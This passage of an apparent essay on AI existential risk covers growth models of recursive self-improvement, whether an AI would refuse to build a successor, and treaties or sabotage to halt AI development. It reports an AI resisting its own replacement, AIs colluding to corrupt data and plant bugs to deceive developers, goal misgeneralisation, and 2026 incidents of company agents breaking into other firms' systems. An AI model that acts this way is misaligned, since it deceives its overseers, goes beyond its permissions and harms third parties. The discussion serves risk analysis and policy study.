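Another reason very fast expansion would be hard to see is that the AI would arrive soon after the light that revealed it. An AI spreading at 99 per cent of the speed of light from ten million light years away would arrive only about 100,000 years after the first light from its expansion. The better evidence against such AIs is that none has reached Earth in 4.5 billion years. Nobody would be here if one had, so the dispute over the anthropic shadow applies here too. On Thomas's reasoning, the fact that none has arrived still counts as evidence.

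### Could AI itself be the filter?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that civilisations develop superintelligence long before they can settle other planets, so a single disaster can destroy them. He suggests that they last only 100 to 200 years once they can communicate by radio. On optimistic assumptions about life, the galaxy produces one such civilisation a century. Only one or two would then exist at any time, which fits with radio searches having found none.

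But this leaves out the AIs that the dead civilisations built. At a rate of one civilisation a century, the galaxy would have produced ten million in the past billion years. If superintelligent AI had killed most of them, millions of AIs would have had time to spread, and Garrett notes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* likewise says it is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would not send out at least quiet probes.

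Garrett's theory works better if the AI dies too. He describes how automated weapons might escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines. But such a war wouldn't require an AI with goals of its own, so it would be a catastrophe from another technology and not from unfriendly AI. Wilman and colleagues point out that other home-grown dangers could have much the same result. The radio silence can also be explained without short lifetimes. If a suitable planet had a one in a million chance of producing a technical civilisation, instead of Garrett's one in ten, civilisations could last ten million years and the galaxy would still contain only about one.

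### What would change the estimate?

For now, neither the survival record nor the silence justifies changing the estimates of *h* much. The record makes a nuclear extinction risk of several per cent a year unlikely, but almost no forecaster proposed a risk that high. The silence is modest evidence for catastrophes that leave nothing behind over AIs that expand, and only if civilisations like ours are common. We also can't use it to date a filter ahead of us, which could act at any time before people settle other stars and might not be a catastrophe. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* concludes that either humanity is unique or the trends in AI flatten before they lead to disaster.

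Finding life on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would strengthen the argument. If life began twice in one solar system, its origin is probably easy, and more of the filter must lie in later steps, some of which may still be ahead of us. The discovery would be much weaker evidence if meteorites had carried life from one planet to the other. Fossils of complex organisms would be worse news than microbes, because they would show that several more steps were easy.

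The remains of extinct civilisations would be the most direct evidence of what destroys them. Ruins with no sign of advanced machines would point to war, disease or collapse. Machines that had outlasted their makers but stayed where they were built would suggest that AI can destroy a civilisation without becoming visible from afar. That would remove the main reason to treat the absence of visible aliens as evidence against AI as the cause.

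Researchers disagree about what finding a living alien civilisation would imply for humanity. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, argues that any discovery short of a civilisation visible on astronomical scales should worry people, since it would mean that others had come far towards that stage and then failed to expand. Wilman and colleagues would be encouraged if signs of technology were about as common as signs of life, because civilisations would then seem to last. Both could be right about a society that had lived quietly on one planet for a million years. It would be evidence that something prevents expansion, but also that a civilisation can survive without expanding.

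## Could self-improvement stall without anyone stopping it?

AI might stop improving before it became dangerous, even if no disaster or law stopped the research. Researchers might run out of good ideas, or their experiments might need more computing power than anyone has. An AI might also decline to build a successor. The likelihood of a stall depends partly on whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems did the research themselves.

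### A model of self-improvement

Economists often describe research with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, let *A* be the level of software, which doubles whenever the same result takes half as much computing power, and let *R* be the research effort. The proportional growth rate of *A* is then, in suitable units,

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given effort produces.

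While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. Once AIs do it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises with *A*. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β), which increases over time if λ/β is above 1 and decreases if it is below 1. The table uses β = 1 and measures all times against the first doubling of *A*.

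| λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 | 30 |
| 1 | Equally long | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 0.29 | 5.8 |

With a λ of 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that an unlimited number would fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. In practice the doublings would stop sooner, because no software can do useful work with almost no computation.

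With a λ of 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and its pace depends on how fast it starts. If AIs achieved the first doubling in a month, ten doublings would take about two and a half years, and the software would by then be a thousand times more efficient. AI could therefore still become dangerous with a λ below 1, even though that rules out an intelligence explosion. Progress would stall only because of something the formula leaves out, such as a ceiling on how good software can get or an input that AI cannot replace.

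### Harder ideas, scarce computing power and slow factories

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

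Thorstad compares the search for new ideas to fishing in a pond where anglers catch the easiest fish first. For every billion dollars spent on research, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive. He expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

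The growth model already allows for this through β, so whether self-improvement stalls depends on whether effort can grow fast enough to compensate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI systems match the combined effort of human researchers, their effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. The estimate multiplies a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running AI by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in available computing power. At that rate, AI could make up for an eighteenfold fall in productivity in about eleven months. But part of the growth comes from larger training runs and more chips, which better software alone cannot supply.

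Experiments may be a tighter limit. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If experiments are indispensable, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Thorstad notes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, however, and AI might also choose experiments better or stop bad ones earlier. An attempt to measure how far research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

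Experiments on small models may not get around the shortage. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that AI training became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If new methods help mainly in large training runs, AIs with a fixed supply of chips could soon run out of improvements they can use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *A* is the level of the software and *T* is the computing power used in training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better software adds nothing until *T* grows too. But they also suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large training runs because they expected more chips every year. If so, AIs without new chips might look for other methods and find them.

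AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call these short-lived gains growth spurts. They expect them because AI is likely to be better at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, than at designing new kinds of model. While a spurt lasted, it would be hard to tell apart from the start of an explosion.

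One of Chalmers's correlation obstacles could also arise if AI improved only slowly at tasks where success is hard to check or training data are scarce. Such an AI might be unable to run a factory, but it would still be dangerous if it could break into almost any computer.

New chips and power stations take years to build, and AI can speed up their design more easily than their construction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of delay as the time between a gain in capability and the faster research that results from it. Even if each gain leads to a larger one, self-improvement will be slow if every round has to wait for construction. AI companies can avoid the wait only by improving the software they run on the chips they already have.

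Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat, and that factories cost billions of dollars. But the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, because companies are buying many more chips as well as better ones. That can't go on indefinitely either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which forecasts such an explosion, estimates that training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they run into limits on electricity and other inputs, probably within a decade. With software gains included, it projects that the effective computing power used in training will grow about fivefold a year over that decade, down from more than tenfold a year until now.

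### Does more computing power buy enough intelligence?

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in areas such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This objection depends heavily on which scale is used. Chess ratings are designed so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so if a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so we can't say which description is right. For self-improvement, the useful question is how much more research a better AI can do, which researchers can try to measure without deciding how intelligent the AI is.

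*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses the mathematics of prediction to argue that self-rewriting has limits. It argues that an AI would have to predict the world much better to become superintelligent this way, and that rewriting itself can help only so much. But the AI might still be able to improve by collecting more data or obtaining more computers.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in ability determined whether someone invented the computer or nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

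In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom presented a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The model assumes that proportional gains do not get harder (β = 0). Bostrom based this assumption on the steady doubling of computer power, which he took to require constant effort. But the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the doubling required growing effort.

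Thorstad concludes that believers in an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof, but he does not claim to have shown that one is impossible. He compares them to the researchers who in 1960 fitted a curve to past population growth and calculated that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The comparison is a fair warning against extending curves. But an AI could become dangerous long before it was a thousand times more intelligent than a person, so the danger could remain even if most of his case is right.

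### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

The usual view is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal (see, for example, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) replies that an AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, so it would not want to improve itself. Chalmers had already listed this kind of refusal among his "motivational defeaters".

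Suppose an AI wants to make paper clips and builds a smarter AI to help. If it rewards the new AI for the clips the new AI makes, it has created a stronger competitor for steel. It could give both systems the same reward, but the successor might still learn a different goal. In Salib's example, the first AI learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor finds that casting them is more efficient and comes to value casting.

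Researchers have seen AIs learn the wrong goal in this way. One group trained an AI to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the AI kept collecting keys it didn't need. An AI that rewrote its own code would run a similar risk, since the new version might have different goals.

Salib thinks AIs will probably be able to understand this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to control a successor's goals. He points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can do leading AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

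That pause would end once an AI learned how to pass on its goals. Salib argues that people would be working on the same problem with about the same ability and might solve it first. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would benefit too. But an AI that solved the problem could keep the solution to itself, and being able to pass on its goals reliably would not make it any safer if those goals were bad.

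An AI might also make a good deal of progress without a general solution. It could use faster chips, gather more data, or make copies of itself that do one job and are then deleted. Salib answers that copies could become competitors, that a much faster mind might develop different goals, and that an AI building its own hardware would give people a better chance of noticing and limiting it. An AI might accept these risks if waiting was worse. For example, an AI that expected its developers to replace it within months might see only a 10 per cent chance of achieving its goals by doing nothing. A successor with a 30 per cent chance of sharing those goals would then be worth building, as long as a failed attempt did no extra harm.

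Salib's argument also depends on the AI caring about what happens after its successor takes over. An AI whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if its successor has different goals. If that task is to train a better model, it will train one. Salib excludes AIs that don't understand their own goals, and he says people could use such tools to improve AI. But an AI could understand its goals and still have none that extend beyond its current task.

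Competition between developers weakens the argument further. A company whose model refused to help with research could retrain it, use another model or rely on its staff, and it would have to act quickly or fall behind its rivals. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate to prevent this. The first few AIs could be better than governments at keeping agreements, since they might be able to inspect one another's code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. He suggests that they could even hold back human researchers by corrupting data and adding bugs to code. But AIs that did this to keep a more powerful AI from taking control would already be deceiving their developers and deciding what people may build, so humans would have lost control anyway.

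His argument is strongest for an AI that has long-term goals, understands its situation and does not expect to be replaced soon. Such an AI might well hesitate. But the coding agents that companies now use to develop their next models fit that description poorly, and they are the systems most likely to start any self-improvement.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Past growth gives a rough estimate of λ/β. If software improves at a constant rate while effort rises, the gain from extra effort must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that *A* triples each year and, based on the growth of staff and chips at AI companies, assume that *R* does too. The ratio is then 1, which is the threshold.

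Other estimates they list put the yearly growth of *A* between 2.5-fold, for the largest models, and tenfold. If *R* still triples, λ/β would lie between 0.8 and 2.1. *R* may also be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in *R* would lower the ratio, so the data don't settle whether it is above or below 1.

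Even a ratio above 1 would not yet produce an explosion, because people still do much of the research and *R* rises by a smaller proportion than *A*. To estimate how much *R* rises, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling *A* adds about 4.5 points to the score. They calculate that if λ/β is 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or chips.

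They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

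The true figure could easily be lower than 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain, and total research effort rises by less than engineers' speed does, because experiments still need chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same 16 points.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came in the last four points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold would also fall to about 7 per cent if *A* grew tenfold a year and *R* still tripled. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out that progress will become self-sustaining soon. A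 firmer conclusion seems unjustified, because the result depends so much on uncertain inputs.

Anthropic's own figures also point to a growing contribution from AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because an AI can write many that add little. Tests by AI companies show that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. We would expect this uneven pattern from a growth spurt, although an explosion might begin the same way.

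METR's finding that development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast doesn't settle the matter either, because AI could double the speed of research once and then not increase it further. The clearest sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be software performance doubling in less and less time while the number of staff and chips stayed the same. Nobody can observe this directly at present, because companies keep adding both. Companies could make the estimates much better by publishing how fast their software is improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

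Even before most of this evidence appeared, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

### Why a stall might not be enough

A stall at roughly human level would still leave the danger of supernumerosity, or sheer numbers, because copies are cheap. If a company could run 100,000 copies when capability stopped rising, and its computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it could run 625,000 two years later. If each copy also needed only a tenth as much computing power each year, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it could run more than 60 million. Efficiency might not keep rising that fast after capability had stalled, but either number of copies would be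 a very large workforce with the same goals and flaws.

Such AIs might also think much faster than people and work without rest. Even Salib, who expects a pause at about human level, says that millions of AIs able to coordinate freely could act like a superintelligence. He warns that AI could hack, deceive people and control weapons without improving itself. A plateau would also have to be low enough to prevent misuse. Cappelen and colleagues count a technical plateau as a survival story only if AI remains too weak for a terrorist group to destroy humanity with it.

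A plateau could also end, because AI companies would have strong reasons to look for a way past it, and a new method or more chips might be enough. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the arguments that language models can't learn to plan just by getting larger, and that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. They think such limits may matter more over the next few decades than over the thousands of years humanity would need to survive.

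## Could governments prevent every dangerous AI from being built?

If AI does not stall by itself, governments could ban further development, but the ban would have to hold everywhere. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

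### How a worldwide halt would work

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Members would stop making general-purpose AI more capable until researchers had shown they could control superintelligence, which might take decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

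The draft's main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would forbid training new models even on that scale.

Governments could check compliance because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing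 models and not training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking.

Better algorithms can improve AI without larger training runs, so the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Permitted training runs would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of secret research.

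If a country openly defied the agreement, the coalition would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could try to disrupt the project in other ways.

### Where the agreement could fail

If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 100 times the permitted computing power today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The drafters therefore insist on restricting research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. An approach other than deep learning might need so few chips that counting them would reveal little.

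Countries could also hide computing power. A cluster of 16 H100s, the permitted size, running at half its rated speed would take two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on the numerical precision, so a single cluster is not a threat today. But if secret research continued at the past rate for two years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in three to five months. A government might also hide a much larger site. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, which is one reason they want an early agreement.

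A country could also withdraw. The draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using AI, so a country that left could resume training almost at once. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. The draft's milder approach is a compromise between safety and cost.

Their plan also depends on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. The draft mostly leaves out controls on use because they would require more intrusive measures. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic suggests that an agreement reached in 2027 or later might well need such controls.

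### How long would countries comply?

Even a well-policed agreement may not last, because computing power can keep growing while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the leader paused alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries, and it would have less and less left to copy.

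Now suppose that both countries pause but computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower began a secret programme one year into the pause, it would have more chips and would catch up in 8.6 months. If it began two years in, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have to discover the programme and respond within that time.

Whether an agreement can hold then depends on what each country gains. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each, a mutual race 1, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country caught in time gets only 1, because its rival starts racing again. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

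*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which falls to 2.5 when *q* reaches 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must pay for more monitoring to keep *q* at that level. They will refuse once it costs either of them more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost to each country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
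| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months; if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and worth more. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the outset, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose these payoffs and costs as illustrations, so the direction of the effects is more believable than the dates.

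A deterrent that works on a calculating government may still be far too weak to stop a reckless one. When the chance of being caught is 32 per cent, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Gan's formula implies that reducing that success rate to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take almost eight times as much monitoring and cost each country about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the agreement.

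Gan's result also points to a remedy, which is for both countries to stop adding chips. The time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so the follower's catch-up time would then stay the same. MIRI's draft tracks new chips but does not stop companies from making them.

### Is a moratorium in a country's own interest?

The usual argument against a ban is that each country does better by racing, whatever the others do. It can win if its rivals stop, and it avoids falling behind if they don't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 a US government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But they find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush could provoke the race that the US government fears.

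Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium. In their model, two countries each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both countries by an amount *C*. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a racing country that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI.

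Suppose the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and they are fairly certain that the more capable side will win. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one country races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable if both governments think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

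If the other country races, pausing is the better choice only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries might pause or both might race, depending on whether they trust each other. If victory brought a smaller advantage, with a *W* of 0.7, the two thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is well ahead, another possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

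Extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as a geopolitical victory would be good, so the model seems to imply that countries should already have paused. One likely reason they haven't is that their governments don't believe the risk is 15 per cent. The model understates how much that belief matters, because in it a country gains speed only by taking risks. If racing brought the same speed advantage but only a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the threshold for a stable mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to about 38.

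A "pause" in this model is also milder than a ban. A country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The model therefore compares careful with hasty development. A decades-long ban would postpone the benefits of superintelligence for everyone, which the model doesn't account for. It also covers only two countries and a single decision, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. But they think the trend is favourable because experts and the public have become more worried. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

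### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might hold one another back even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, a country that controlled a superintelligence could threaten its rivals, and a country that lost control of one could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to deter it. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

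This works only if countries can see how far their rivals have got and can reach the projects they want to stop. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. That balance would be hard to achieve and maintain. They rate the danger of war in such a world as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium.

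The threat could also become more violent over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI-driven advances in surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, the only threat left would be a missile strike on a rival's data centres, and a government might not believe that threat until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Countries will therefore probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the task is to make those threats more stable. This is plausible, but past sabotage has mostly delayed programmes without ending them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a secret weapons programme whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991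 Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer worm, which security researchers found in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Iran installed more.

### What have earlier bans achieved?

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have them today. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Inspection was easier because making bomb material takes large, conspicuous plants, much as training a leading AI now takes large data centres.

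But nine nuclear powers count as a success only because humanity can survive that many. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If a single country with the forbidden technology had been enough to destroy the world, the treaty would have failed. AI may also be harder to police, because people can copy algorithms in seconds and, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles.

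The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 without provision for inspections. Talks to add them collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet it expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Foreign governments suspected an accident but could not prove it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. MIRI's draft agreement relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect secret AI research. The Soviet case suggests that a closed society could defeat such methods for a long time.

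Researchers have shown more restraint over human cloning. Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning babies, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. But cloning is unreliable, repels most people and offers no military advantage, so few have tried hard to break the bans. Restraint has been less reliable with editing human embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, despite a broad scientific consensus against it. A third child followed. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may have deterred others but came after all three children were born.

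These cases show that governments can slow a technology and limit how many people use it. None of them shows that a ban can stop every determined actor when the technology is useful and the materials are available. Slowing AI could still help because it might give researchers time to learn how to control it, but safety would then come from their work rather than from the ban itself.

### Would full prevention need total surveillance?

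In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his example, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be thousands of people, and governments could hardly ban the materials.

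Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could be stable only if governments could stop almost anyone from acting in secret and could enforce this in every country. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human monitors. He does not recommend building this now, but thinks people should take seriously the possibility that they will need it.

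AI is not yet something anyone can build at home. Scher and colleagues concede that if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. A rough calculation suggests how soon that could happen. A home computer that does 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second does about 1.6 × 10²¹ in a year. If the computing power needed to train a model keeps falling threefold a year, then in about six years such a computer could train, within a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. Lack of memory or data might make the wait much longer, and better home computers would shorten it.

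The strongest objection to such surveillance is that it could make tyranny permanent. A government that sees everything can suppress its opponents as easily as it suppresses illegal research, and under a world government there would be no free country left to help those opponents or show a better alternative. Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a ban enforced this way might only replace one catastrophe with another.

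Scher and colleagues answer the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of permanently harmful political conditions under a global halt as medium, the same as under sabotage deterrence and lower than if the US government raced to dominate AI. This defence of a halt is reasonable as long as inspectors watch only data centres and a limited group of researchers, but it would be much weaker if they had to monitor every home, as they might if the restrictions on research failed.

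### Could an accident bring about a ban?

After a disaster, governments might accept sacrifices that they would reject now. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a ban could come about through long public reflection, through persuasion by AI systems themselves, or through accidents. Accidents could convince leaders that the danger was real and give them an obvious capability to ban jointly. Cappelen and colleagues note that small accidents are fairly likely but may change little, while an accident large enough to force a ban is less likely and might be too large to survive.

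A large accident would lead to a ban only if people were sure that an AI caused it and that engineers could not easily have prevented it. Otherwise, they would blame human error or fix that particular fault and carry on. A near-miss might also be enough, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that supporters of a ban could fake an accident.

The clearest parallel is the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It injured nobody, yet orders for new reactors in the United States stopped for decades. But France went on building them, and American engineers completed two more in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. By contrast, no country has banned cars, even though road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

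### What did governments and companies do in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Several companies then voluntarily slowed their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

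OpenAI paused training again in September after another incident. It planned to resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). These pauses show that companies can stop training quickly when they choose to. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and all of them were trying to repair faults in systems they still intended to develop, the response Cappelen and colleagues predicted.

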